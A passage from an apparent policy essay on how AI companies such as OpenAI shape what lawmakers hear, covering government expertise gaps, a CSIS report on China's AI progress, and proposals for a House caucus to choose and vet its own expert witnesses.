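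The labs have the means to do this. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI enlarged its policy team as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the country. OpenAI has also funded or supplied tools to many of the organisations whose views lawmakers might seek. An independent researcher usually has no policy staff to arrange a meeting, and a small hospital can't easily spare its only security engineer for a day in Washington. Lawmakers who wait for experts to come to them will therefore mostly meet those backed by an organisation, though none of this shows that OpenAI has hidden opposing views.

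Defenders of company involvement usually argue that governments lack the necessary expertise. OpenAI, more precisely, says the federal government has classified intelligence and knowledge of cyber, biological and nuclear threats that no company can match, but that policymakers have little insight into how far AI is speeding up its own development. It also says CAISI needs more money, faster hiring, secure computers and help from other agencies. On this view, a lab knows more than officials about what its next model can do, though they may know more about the capabilities of hostile states.

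Hiring more experts won't help if officials don't consult the ones they have. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials may not have consulted Katie Moussouris, who was already advising the Commerce Department.

Outside institutions can supply some of the missing knowledge. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a national strategy and considers how soon China might match the best American models. It says the timing is hard to estimate, but that most assessments expect this in less than a year, if it hasn't happened already. Researchers without access to unreleased models can't settle such questions alone, so lawmakers will still need information from the labs.

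The House caucus could choose which practitioners to hear from rather than leave that to the labs. It could ask each company for a list of the practitioners it consulted on a subject, select some, and invite others with no connection to the company. It could ask all of them to disclose who pays them and whether they use the lab's restricted models. Written statements and video calls would make it easier for small organisations to take part. Some of the practitioners who know a model best will have signed confidentiality agreements, so the caucus would also need the companies to let them answer questions, in a closed meeting if the details could help an attacker.
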